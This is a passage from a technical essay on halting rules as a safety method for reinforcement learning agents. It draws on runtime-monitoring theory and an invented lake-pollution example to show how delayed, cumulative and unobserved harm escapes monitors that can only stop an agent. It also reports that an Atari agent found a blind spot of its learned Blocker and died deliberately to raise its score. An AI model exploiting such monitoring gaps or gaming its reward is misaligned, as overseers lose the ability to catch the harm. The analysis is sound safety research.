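# Delayed, cumulative and unobserved harm as limits on safety by halting

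## How a halting rule works and what it assumes

A halting rule ends a learning agent's run as soon as an observer sees a specified sign of trouble. The observer only has to recognise damage when it appears and stop the run, so nobody needs to list in advance everything the agent must not do. Engineers who train robots in simulation have used such rules for years, mostly to save time, and since about 2021 researchers have also studied them as a way to make the trained agent safe. How far that works depends on how harm appears, because some harm shows late, some builds up from small steps, and some happens where nobody is looking.

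### Agents, episodes and the judge

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the *agent*, by trial and error. At each step the world is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, the world passes to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the step. The agent's *policy* specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the customary letters $s$, $a$, $r$ and $\pi$ for state, action, reward and policy. An *episode* is one run of the agent from a start state until it finishes, reaches a time limit or is halted. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes to raise the total reward per episode.

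Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. $\gamma$ can also represent the probability that the agent keeps running after each step. If the agent has a 1% chance of being switched off after every step, it has about a 37% chance of still running 100 steps from now. Several of the methods below use this equivalence between discounting and the risk of a halt.

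The *judge* is the person, program or model that watches the agent and decides whether to halt it. The judge does not see the state of the world. It sees observations $o_1, o_2, \dots$, one per step: a camera image, a force reading, a line in a log. A halting rule is then a function $h$ that takes all observations so far and returns 1 for "halt" or 0 for "go on". The episode ends at step

$$\tau = \min\{\,t : h(o_1, \dots, o_t) = 1\,\}$$

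or runs to its natural end if $h$ never returns 1. Probability theory has a name for such a $\tau$: it is a *stopping time*, which means that anyone who knows the observations up to step $t$ can tell whether the halt has come by then. "Sell when the price first reaches 100" is a stopping time. "Sell at the highest price of the year" is not, since in June nobody knows what December will bring. Some rules halt only with a certain probability, and the definition still fits them if the judge's throw of the dice counts among the observations.

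If two situations have produced identical observations so far, the judge must therefore treat them the same way, apart from any randomness in its decision, even if one of them is leading to disaster.

### Four forms of the rule

The bluntest form halts at the violation itself. Simulated walking robots fall over a great deal early in training, and engineers end the episode when they do, since nothing that happens on the floor helps a robot learn to walk. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turned this habit into a safety method. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the constrained version each action also has a cost $c$, and the agent must earn as much reward as it can over a fixed number of steps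 while its total cost stays within a budget $C$. Sun and colleagues replaced that problem with an ordinary one that has a trapdoor:

1. Keep a running total of the cost, $b_t = c_1 + \dots + c_t$.
2. As long as $b_t \le C$, pay the usual reward.
3. Once $b_t > C$, move the agent to an end state that it cannot leave, and pay a fixed end reward $r_e$.

As a formula, the new reward is

$$r'(s,b,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } b \le C \\ r_e & \text{if } b > C. \end{cases}$$

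Their main theoretical result is that for a low enough $r_e$, the new problem and the constrained one have the same best policy. A policy that stays within the budget never meets the trapdoor, so it earns the same reward in both problems. A policy that overspends keeps what it earned before the violation and then receives $r_e$, and if $r_e$ is low enough, that total is less than what the best policy within the budget earns. The proof covers worlds without randomness and with a fixed episode length. It assumes that some policy can stay within the budget, and it takes the cost $c$ as given. If the designer left some harm out of $c$, the theorem still holds, but the best policy may do any amount of that harm.

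In a maze with lava, Sun and colleagues' agent succeeded in 10 of 10 runs at the easy level and 8 of 10 at the hard level, where two established methods for constrained problems succeeded in 0 and 1. Halting also leaves the agent fewer states to learn about, since it never wanders through forbidden ones, but the agent sees little of the world beyond the places where its episodes end. For tasks with a positive cost budget, Sun and colleagues mostly set the budget to zero in practice, which ends the episode at the first cost of any size. They describe how this fails when the only way to the goal crosses a forbidden strip once, because the agent never learns how to behave on the far side.

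A four-legged robot exposes a worse problem with the hard stop. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for Constraints as Terminations), gave such a robot more than 60 limits on torque, joint speed, foot force and posture. At the start of training the robot is always breaking one of them. A rule that halts at any violation therefore cuts off every reward, and the agent has nothing to learn from. Their answer was to halt with a probability that grows with the violation:

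$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max} \, \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest recent excess over that limit, and "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The ceiling $p_i^{\max}$ is 1 for limits that the robot must never break, such as those on knee or body collisions. For the other limits, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Suppose the ceiling is 0.25 and the torque exceeds its limit by half of the largest recent excess. Then $\delta$ is 0.125, and the reward for that step and all later ones shrinks by an eighth.

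The algorithm multiplies the reward by $1-\delta$, which on average has the same effect as stopping the simulated robot at random with probability $\delta$, but the robot keeps walking. Chane-Sane and colleagues then put the trained policy on a real robot. Because the halt exists only in the reward calculation, any protection has to come from what the agent has learned. In simulation on flat ground, the trained robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a rival method that the team had reimplemented, and it also earned more reward. A version with the hard stop of Sun and colleagues earned no reward.

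Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to a simulated spacecraft with two arms, training it to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it and bring it to rest. They had to change the formula because $c_i^{\max}$ is set by the largest excess anywhere in the task. If the approach overshoots a limit by a wide margin, small overshoots during the grip, where precision matters, have little effect. They therefore split each such limit into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only near contact. The trained craft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 randomised trials.

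Both of these methods need a designer who can write the cost down. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, considered an outside observer whose reasons the agent does not know, such as a passenger in a self-driving car who puts up with a few bad manoeuvres and then ends the trip. In their Termination MDP each action adds a hidden cost to the observer's tally, and at step $h$ the observer halts the agent with probability

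$$\rho\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t - b\right), \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The constant $b$ sets how high the tally can go before a halt becomes likely. With $b = 5$, an agent with a tally of 0 faces a 0.7% chance of a halt at each step. At a tally of 5 the chance is 50%, and at 10 it is above 99%. Costs can also be negative, so good behaviour can lower the tally.

The agent observes only whether it was halted. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that this is enough to recover the hidden costs, because every step without a halt is also evidence. Their bound on the error for a given action in a given state roughly halves when the agent has tried that action there four times as often. The bound gets much worse when the tally is far above or below $b$, because one more cost then barely changes the probability of a halt, which makes it hard to tell which actions were costly.

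They also tried the model on people. Five supervisors watched recordings from a driving game and stopped the agent in situations of "continual discomfort", producing 512 halts. The team then trained a model on these halts to stand in for the passenger. The basic version of their method scored 8.3, against 7.4 for ordinary training with a fixed penalty per halt, but that gap is well within the spread between runs. A version that also penalized the agent for estimated discomfort at every step scored 11.8, a real difference. These scores measure the reward the agent collected rather than anyone's comfort.

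These methods all solve a different problem from the original one with a budget. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) identifies that problem for rules that depend only on the present state and action. Each action gets a probability $\alpha$ of continuing, the reward becomes $\alpha r$ and the discount factor becomes $\gamma\alpha$. The matching constraint sets a minimum probability that the agent is still running at a randomly drawn moment, rather than a cap on total cost. The paper shows that, even with only two states and two actions, this probability can stay fixed while the expected total cost grows without limit.

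The human emergency stop is the oldest and least formal of the four. A person watches, decides and presses a button, and the function $h$ sits in that person's head. *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robot arms by hand, has a version of it for training: the operator holds a button, which pauses the policy, and then guides the arm. The procedure softens the jolt at the changeover but comes with no formal guarantee on the worst-case force. *UniIntervene++* (2026) keeps human takeover as an external safety backstop and leaves the routine decisions about when to step in to a second learned agent. (A person can also block single dangerous actions and let the run go on.)

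*Q-OIL* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned. They tended to step in when its progress stalled. These takeovers were meant to help the robot, so they are weak evidence of how people react in an emergency, but they do suggest that an agent cannot treat every human intervention as a sign of harm.

### The case for safety by halting

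The claim that halting makes an agent safe rests on four premises.

1. Harm changes what the judge observes.
2. It does so while stopping still prevents most of the harm.
3. The judge can recognise it from what the rule keeps in memory, whether that is one step or one episode.
4. Halts teach the agent to avoid the causes of harm, and not merely the halt.

While the judge is watching, safety depends on the first three assumptions. If any of them fails, the rule can work exactly as designed and the harm still happens. The fourth matters as soon as anyone trains the agent on its halts, and once the judge is no longer watching, safety depends entirely on it, as with the walking robot.

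The lava maze meets the first three premises by construction. Stepping into lava is the harm, the judge detects it on the same step, and one step is enough to recognise it. The good results are evidence about premise 4 when the other three are guaranteed. None of the experiments above tested harm that occurs at some distance from the action that caused it.

The methods differ a good deal in how much of the past they count. Constraints as Terminations counts only one step, while the early-terminated MDP adds up costs over the episode. In the driving game, Tennenholtz and colleagues gave the observer a memory of 30 decisions, to imitate a passenger who forgets old mistakes. Milosevic and colleagues point out that a rule based on the present state and action cannot enforce a budget exactly unless the state includes the cost accumulated so far. All of these tallies reset with each episode.

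Premise 4 has partial support at best. The equivalence that Sun and colleagues proved shows that a harsh enough halt can make the best policy comply, but only with the limit on the cost that the rule measures. Milder halts provide less assurance. According to *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which applies Constraints as Terminations to a robot for the Moon, the best policy will in general keep breaking a soft limit whenever the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from a halt. Even an agent that learns perfectly from halts learns to avoid whatever triggers them. This is the same as avoiding harm only where halts and harm coincide, so premise 4 depends on the other three.

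### A plant on a lake

We can test the premises with an invented example. An agent runs a plant on the edge of a lake, in episodes of 200 steps. At each step it chooses how much waste to discharge, from 0 to 5 units. Discharging more waste increases output, which increases reward.

The waste takes 50 steps to travel to the far shore, where it collects. It does not decay. Write $u_t$ for the discharge at step $t$ and $S_t$ for the stock at the shore. Then

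$$S_t = S_{t-1} + u_{t-50},$$

where for the first 50 steps of an episode the arriving waste is whatever was already on its way when the episode began. Fish at the shore start to die, visibly, when the stock exceeds 100 units.

The judge stands at the shore and looks for dead fish. The halting rule ends the episode as soon as there are any, which is at the first step with $S_t > 100$. A halt stops the discharge immediately but does not affect waste already in the water.

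Between episodes, the step counter resets to zero and the agent starts a new run, but nobody cleans the lake. The waste already at the shore stays there, and the waste still in transit keeps moving. The judge cannot see dissolved waste, has no gauge on the plant's outlet, and keeps no record from one episode to the next.

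## What a monitor that can only stop the agent can guarantee

The judge at the lake can only stop the plant. Many computer security mechanisms have the same power, from firewalls to the part of an operating system that shuts a program down when it tries to use memory it isn't allowed to. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that such a mechanism, if it cannot look ahead, can enforce only a class of requirements called *safety properties*, and not all of those. This limit applies to anything that can only watch and stop, including halting rules.

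### Three conditions

Schneider's monitor watches a running program, the *target*. It sees each step just before the step happens and either allows it or terminates the target. It has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the target will do later or would have done in other circumstances. The judge is in a weaker position because it learns about an action only through an observation that comes afterwards. The judge therefore cannot guarantee anything that this monitor cannot.

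A *policy* determines which programs are acceptable. Let $\hat P(\sigma)$ mean that the single run $\sigma$ is acceptable. A monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold.

1. The policy judges each run on its own. If $\Pi$ is the set of runs that a program can produce, the program complies exactly when every one of them is acceptable:
$$P(\Pi) \iff \forall \sigma \in \Pi:\ \hat P(\sigma)$$

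2. Once an opening stretch is unacceptable, no continuation redeems it. For every finite opening $x$ and every continuation $y$:
$$\neg \hat P(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg \hat P(xy)$$

3. Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after finitely many steps. With $\sigma[..i]$ for the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$:
$$\neg \hat P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i:\ \neg \hat P(\sigma[..i])$$

The first condition is needed because the monitor observes only one run. Some familiar requirements fail it, such as the requirement that a program not leak a secret through its output. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on whether its output would have been different if the secret had been different, and no single run contains that information. The second condition is needed because the target may stop at any moment. If the monitor allowed an unacceptable opening because later steps might correct it,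 and the run then ended, the whole run would be unacceptable. The third condition is needed because a monitor that terminates a run has to do so at a particular step.

Any unacceptable run has a finite opening that is already unacceptable, by the third condition, and every continuation of that opening is also unacceptable, by the second. This fits the definition of a safety property, a requirement on single runs whose every violation can be recognised from a finite opening. For example, "the program never deletes a file" is a safety property, but "the program eventually answers" is not, because the program could still answer however long it has been silent.

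### Two worked policies

Schneider also showed how to build a monitor for a safety property. A *security automaton* has a set of states and a list of permitted moves between them. It reads the target's steps one at a time, and if it has no permitted move for the next step, the monitor terminates the target. His first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Two states are enough:

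| State | Next step is FileRead | Next step is Send | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Move to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | Terminate | Stay |

Suppose a program sends a greeting, reads a file, does some arithmetic and tries to send a second message. The monitor allows the greeting. Reading the file moves the automaton to its other state, the arithmetic doesn't change the state, and the monitor terminates the program before it sends the second message. The monitor needs one bit of memory to do this. It works only if "Send" covers every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warns that some of those ways may be hard to find.

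Another of his automata monitors a shop and, once a customer has paid, blocks every step by the seller except delivering the service. It cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who stops has taken no forbidden step. A monitor that can only stop an agent cannot prevent harm caused by inaction, such as the agent's failure to switch on a pump.

His treatment of waiting times shows how much the wording of a policy can matter. Suppose several users share a resource.

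- "Nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, since any wait so far could end at the next step.
- "Nobody waits more than 10 seconds" is a safety property, because a wait of 11 seconds is a violation that nothing can undo. It is still unenforceable. The monitor can stop the program, but time goes on passing and the user goes on waiting.
- "Nobody waits more than 10 execution steps" is enforceable. The monitor terminates the program before the eleventh step, and a terminated program takes no more steps.

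In the last case, the user may still never get the resource. The monitor can enforce the policy because the policy now counts something that stops when the program stops. This does not mean that the policy still expresses what the designer cared about.

By Schneider's result, any policy that a stopping monitor can enforce is a safety property, but not every safety property can be enforced this way. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) adds the further reason that stopping can itself break the policy. For example, a monitor that can only end programs can't enforce a rule that every program must perform a certain step before it ends. The same problem arises when an agent has opened a valve and must close it before stopping.

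### Events that the monitor can see but not prevent

The trouble with seconds is that a clock tick is an event the monitor can only watch. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this distinction into the theory. They divide the events of a run into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent by terminating the target, and *only observable* ones, which happen whatever the monitor does. Two of their policies look much alike:

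- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- After a request, a delivery must follow within three time units.

A monitor can enforce the rule about logins by counting the ticks after a failure and blocking any login that comes too early. It cannot prevent the failure, but the rule is broken only when somebody logs in too early, and the monitor controls logins.

The rule about deliveries is different. The run "request, tick, tick, tick" has not broken the rule, because the delivery may come next. If a fourth tick comes first, the deadline has passed, and the monitor could not prevent that tick. It could have blocked the request, but that would also have stopped all the runs in which the delivery would have arrived on time.

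Basin and colleagues require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that it stops every run that would break the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that it never terminates a run that complies. They refine the definition of a safety property to require that every unacceptable run have an opening that no possible continuation can make acceptable and that does not end in an event the monitor can observe but not prevent. This condition is necessary for enforcement. It is also sufficient if the empty run is acceptable and a computer can decide whether a given opening still has an acceptable continuation.

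A designer can check the condition automatically. If the policy is a finite automaton with at most one move per event, the check searches for a state in which an event the monitor can only observe would make an acceptable run unacceptable. The problem is decidable for finite automata in general, but solving it can take a great deal of computation. Basin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve it for automata with an unlimited stack.

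### Monitors that can hold actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can suppress steps that the target attempts and insert steps of its own. It can therefore withhold a series of steps while the target continues as if they had happened, then release them once the series is acceptable. Databases similarly record a transaction's changes provisionally and make them visible only when the transaction is complete.

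A monitor that can only stop programs cannot enforce a policy under which any program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. This policy is not a safety property, because a program that has not yet performed the audit may still do so. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back all of the program's actions until the audit occurs and then releasing them. If the audit never occurs, it releases nothing.

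The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*. Under such a property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release what it holds. Every safety property qualifies, as do many other requirements. The rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens does not qualify if there are several resources. The program can open the second before it closes the first, the third before it closes the second, and so on, so that some resource is always open.

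All this assumes that the monitor can delay a step. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see whether the program misuses it, and only then decide whether to send the email. Steps whose effect depends on their timing cause the same difficulty.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) puts these models into one scheme that sorts events by what the monitor can do about them.

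| Kind of event | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before handling a request |
| Observable | No | No | A tick of the clock |

In these terms, Schneider treats every event as suppressible, and Ligatti and colleagues treat every event as controllable. Khoury and Hallé use "suppressible" for what Basin and colleagues call "controllable". A monitor can halt a run only when it can block the next event.

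### What this means for harm

None of these papers deals with physical damage or learning agents, so applying them to the lake is an inference. It requires treating the plant and the lake as one system, whose events include the agent's actions, the arrival of waste and the death of fish. A monitor with a valve on the outlet could block a discharge, but it could not block the arrival of waste already in the water or the death of a fish already exposed to it.

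"The stock at the shore never exceeds 100 units" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite step and nothing later can undo it. But the violation is completed by an arrival, which the monitor can observe but not block, so the rule has the same defect as the deadline for deliveries.

The way out is to move the limit from the damage to the action that causes it. Let $U_t = u_1 + \dots + u_t$ be the total discharge up to step $t$, and suppose that the episode begins with a clean lake. Given the 50-step delay,

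$$S_{t+50} = U_t.$$

Exactly the same runs therefore break a limit of 100 on the shore stock and a limit of 100 on the total discharge, as long as somebody follows each run until all the waste has arrived. But a monitor at the outlet stops the plant sooner than the judge at the shore. If the plant discharges 5 units per step, the 21st discharge would take the total to 105. That discharge is the commitment point, the action after which the harm will occur even if the agent is stopped at once. The monitor stops the plant before it, while the judge halts the plant at step 71.

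The outlet rule needs a gauge and a valve, which the judge in the example lacks. Unlike watching for dead fish, it also requires someone to know that the waste will reach the shore and how much of it the fish can tolerate.

A monitor also needs memory to prevent harm that builds up. If the plant discharges whole units, the outlet rule needs an automaton with 101 states, one for each permitted total from 0 to 100. With fewer states, two different totals, say 40 and 70, would have to share one. If the plant then discharged another 31 units, one run would reach a harmless 71 and the other a harmful 101, but the automaton would treat both alike. It would either miss the harm or halt a safe run.

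Schneider noted that some safety properties need memory that grows without limit, such as a rule that a variable must at every step equal the sum of all its earlier values. He did not expect this to matter much, because the policies in real systems need only modest storage. The outlet rule also needs very little memory, but enforcing it requires keeping a running total across episodes, and the judge in the example keeps no record. Hamlen and colleagues discuss a more limited type of monitor, studied by Philip Fong, that records which kinds of event have occurred in a run but not how often or in what order. Such a monitor can enforce "no Send after FileRead" but not a limit on total discharge, because its memory does not change after the first discharge.

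Another problem arises when harm means that things turned out worse than they would have otherwise. If the fish die during a heatwave, the waste may have killed them, or they may have been going to die anyway. The record of the run can be identical in both cases, so no test of the run alone can distinguish them. The requirement "the plant makes the fish no worse off" therefore fails the first of Schneider's conditions, because it compares the actual run with one that never took place.

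Hamlen and colleagues analyse a similar case in which a folder contains a file whose existence must stay secret, and a program complies if it behaves exactly as it would have without the file. They show that no monitor can enforce this in general. Running a second copy of the program without the file and comparing the two does not help, because the copies may behave equivalently without keeping in step, and the monitor could wait indefinitely for one to catch up. Altering the program in advance so that the file never appears in its listings does work, because it removes the need to decide whether the program would have reacted to the file.

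A designer can sometimes fix the comparison beforehand, for example by setting the number of deaths to expect in a heatwave of a given strength. If the monitor records the temperature, the question of whether deaths exceeded that number can again be answered from a single run, but the answer is only as accurate as the designer's number.

### Does it help that every episode ends?

One might object that the theory is about endless runs, while the agent at the lake runs for 200 steps. On this view, leaving aside any waste still in transit, we can always tell at the end of an episode whether it went well, so every violation should be caught.

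Formally, if every episode has at most 200 steps, the whole episode counts as a finite opening stretch, so every requirement on single episodes becomes a safety property. When all runs are finite, an edit automaton can enforce any requirement that a computer can check and that the empty run satisfies. In the method Hamlen and colleagues describe, the automaton suppresses every event until the run is over, then either replays the whole sequence or discards it.

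For the plant, that would mean sending all the waste to a holding tank during the episode and emptying the tank into the lake only if the total is at most 100 units. This is a good precaution where someone can build the tank, because the plant can run without releasing waste into the lake. An agent that trades, sends messages or drives a car has to act on the world during the episode, so nobody can hold back its actions until the end.

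Without a tank, a monitor that reaches its verdict at step 200 has nothing left to stop. The verdict may still be useful as a training signal, but it does not protect the lake. Hamlen and colleagues give an example from computing in which even a much earlier verdict is too late. A service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next one. The policy is that no program may use the resource after announcing that it has finished. There are two ways to judge a run:

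- Object to the announcement, if the program could still use the resource afterwards.
- Object to the later use, when it happens.

Both tests reject exactly the same programs. The first would prevent the harm, but no algorithm can carry it out for every program, because that would require predicting the program's behaviour. The second is easy to carry out, but by the time it detects anything, two programs may already be holding the resource. The outlet rule and the shore rule differ in the same way, except that the early test at the lake requires only addition.

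### The price of a stricter rule

When a monitor cannot enforce the rule a designer wants, it may be able to enforce a stricter one. Schneider points out that if the original rule allows every run that the stricter one allows, then enforcing the stricter rule also enforces the original. But the stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs, and in the extreme case it forbids all runs.

The policy "No Send after FileRead" is a substitute for the real aim of keeping file contents from leaking, which no monitor can enforce exactly. The policy prevents leaks through messages, but it also terminates a program that reads a settings file and then sends an unrelated greeting.

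At the lake, the strictness of the substitute depends on what the monitor can do. For a single episode that begins with a clean lake:

| Rule at the outlet | What the monitor needs | A harmless run that the rule forbids |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 units in total | Gauge, valve, running total | None, if all the waste reaches the shore |
| At most 0.5 units in any step | Gauge, valve | A single discharge of 5 units |
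| No discharge | Valve | Any run with a total above 0 and up to 100 |

A monitor with no memory has to limit each step to 0.5 units, since 200 such steps add up to 100. This limit keeps the fish alive, but it also rules out a run that would have brought the shore to only a twentieth of the harmful level.

Uncertainty about the lake can also make the rule stop harmless runs. Suppose a current carries away between none and half of the waste, and the designer does not know how much. A rule that is safe in every case has to assume that none of it leaves, so the limit stays at 100 units. If half does leave, the shore reaches 100 units only when the plant has discharged 200, and the rule needlessly stops every run with a total between 100 and 200. Raising the limit to 150 would allow half of that range, but the fish would die if the current carried nothing away.

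## Delayed harm within an episode: when stopping comes too late

A monitor at the outlet would stop the plant before its 21st discharge. The judge at the shore has to wait for dead fish while the plant keeps discharging. How much harm is added during the wait depends on how fast the agent causes harm and how long the harm takes to show.

### The commitment point, the damage and the halt

Three moments matter in an episode that goes wrong: the commitment point, the *first visible damage*, which is the first harmful change in what the judge observes, and the halt. In the lava maze all three fall on the same step. At the lake they do not. The time between the causing action and the first visible damage is the *onset delay*, and the judge's reaction time comes on top of it. *Committed harm* is harm that the agent has already caused but that is not yet visible at the moment of halting. If the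 agent causes harm at a steady rate,

$$\text{committed harm} \approx \text{rate of harm} \times \text{onset delay}.$$

If the lake starts clean and the plant discharges 5 units per step, the 21st discharge makes the damage inevitable, and the judge halts the plant at step 71. By then the plant has released $71 \times 5 = 355$ units, of which 105 are at the shore and 250 (5 units per step for 50 steps) are still in transit. Although the judge reacts instantly, the stock at the shore will still rise to about 3.5 times the limit.

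| Discharge per step | Commitment point | First dead fish and halt | Released by the halt | Still in transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | Step 21 | Step 71 | 355 units | 250 units |
| 2 units | Step 51 | Step 101 | 202 units | 100 units |
| 1 unit | Step 101 | Step 151 | 151 units | 50 units |

Slowing the agent down therefore reduces committed harm even if nobody knows where the commitment point is. It also reduces output, and it doesn't prevent the damage. (At 0.6 units per step, the fish would die only after the episode had ended, a case the next section covers.) Each step the judge takes to react adds another step's release, so if the judge needed 10 steps, a plant running at 5 units per step would release another 50 units.

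A more sensitive judge may not fix this, because early warning signs are useful only if the harm still on its way when they appear is small enough to tolerate. Suppose the judge has a gauge at the shore that detects the first trace of waste, and the rule halts the plant at that point. At 5 units per step, the first trace arrives at step 51, when the plant has already released 255 units, so no threshold at the shore, however low, can save the fish. At 1 unit per step, a threshold of 50 units can save them, because another 50 units are in transit when the plant halts, which brings the total to exactly 100.

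### A human who blocks catastrophes

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), the best-known early experiment with a human supervisor, gave that person more power than the judge at the lake has. The human saw the screen of an Atari game and each action the learning agent proposed. If an action looked catastrophic, the human replaced it with a safe one before it reached the game and penalized the agent, and the game continued.

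Two of the researchers did this for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so they could keep up. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions, and it supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. They set its threshold low to miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting that it would block some harmless actions.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the team chose three outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In Pong the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Without supervision, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With supervision, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, supervision cut deaths fiftyfold, from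 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not eliminate them.

Road Runner was harder partly because an agent can score more by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where scoring is easier than on the second. An early version of the Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the agent found a spot at the very top of the screen where it could wait for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger there. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level.

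Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, the researchers attributed this to *catastrophic forgetting*: once an agent plays well, catastrophes disappear from its recent experience, and further training overwrites what it learned about them. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The catastrophes stopped completely only when the researchers switched learning off and made the agent always take its most probable action.

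These results apply to *locally avoidable* catastrophes, meaning those that a change of course just beforehand still prevents. The team chose them deliberately. The paddle, for example, can always move up again before it enters the forbidden zone. The human therefore only needs to recognise that trouble is imminent, and doesn't need to be good at the game.

Losing a point in Pong is a *non-local* catastrophe. Just before the ball gets past, the paddle often cannot reach it in time, and the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent the loss, the human would have to spot that error when it happens, which takes much more understanding of the game. Saunders and colleagues did not test this, and they expected their method to be more useful where catastrophes are locally avoidable.

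The death of the fish is a non-local catastrophe. A person at the outlet who could block any discharge would see no difference between the 20th and the 21st. To know to block the 21st, they would need the same running total and knowledge of the lake that the outlet rule relies on.

Even the simple catastrophes took a lot of human labour. The total labelling time is the time per label, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In Pong that was $0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120$, or about 4.4 hours. The number of observations per catastrophe was small because the agent was still clumsy and attempted catastrophes often. If the agent had started out skilled at avoiding them, that number would have been about 100,000 and the labelling would have taken 110 days. Delayed harm would presumably also increase the time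 per label, since a person who must judge an action by what happens hundreds of frames later has to think harder or wait longer.

### States with no way back

An action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which nobody can avoid disaster. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of control engineering.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) assume that an engineer has listed the unsafe states, such as collisions. They call a state *irrecoverable* if it isn't on that list but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to a state that is. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes at once.

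Everything else is safe in a strong sense, because from each remaining state some course of action avoids the unsafe states forever. These states form the largest set within which safety can still be kept. The technical name is the *maximal controlled-invariant safe set*, written $\Omega^*$. An action is safe in state $s$ if every state it could lead to also lies in $\Omega^*$:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\,a : \text{every possible next state is in } \Omega^*\,\}$$

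At the lake, $\Omega^*$ contains the states in which the waste at the shore and the waste in transit add up to at most 100 units. From any of these the plant can stop discharging and the fish will live. With a clean start and 5 units per step, the episode passes through all three kinds of state:

| Steps | Total released | Stock at the shore | Kind of state | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
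| 1 to 20 | 5 to 100 | 0 | Safe | Live fish |
| 21 to 70 | 105 to 350 | 0 to 100 | Irrecoverable | Live fish |
| 71 | 355 | 105 | Unsafe | Dead fish |

The commitment point is the action that leaves $\Omega^*$. A halting rule based on visible damage stops the agent only when it enters the unsafe states, 50 steps later. The delay would not matter if a supervisor could find the edge of $\Omega^*$ and act there. Researchers have tried to find the edge by counting back from past failures, simulating the future and learning how risky each action is.

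### Counting back from a failure

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) tried to fix the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues later observed in Pong. After each catastrophe, their program labelled the last $k_r$ states before it as dangerous, where $k_r$ is the *fear radius*, and the earlier states of that episode as safe. It kept the dangerous examples permanently and used them to train a second network, the *fear model*, to predict whether a catastrophe was at most $k_r$ steps away. It then penalized the agent in proportion to the predicted probability.

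In a toy game where the agent earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far, a radius of 5 was enough. Agents with the fear model stopped falling within 14 runs, while ordinary ones kept falling periodically. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a short radius gave mixed results. In the bad runs, the fear model flagged danger exactly 5 steps before the pole fell or the cart left the screen, when it was too late to correct. The team chose a radius of 20 instead, explaining that a radius that is too small flags only states from which the catastrophe is inevitable.

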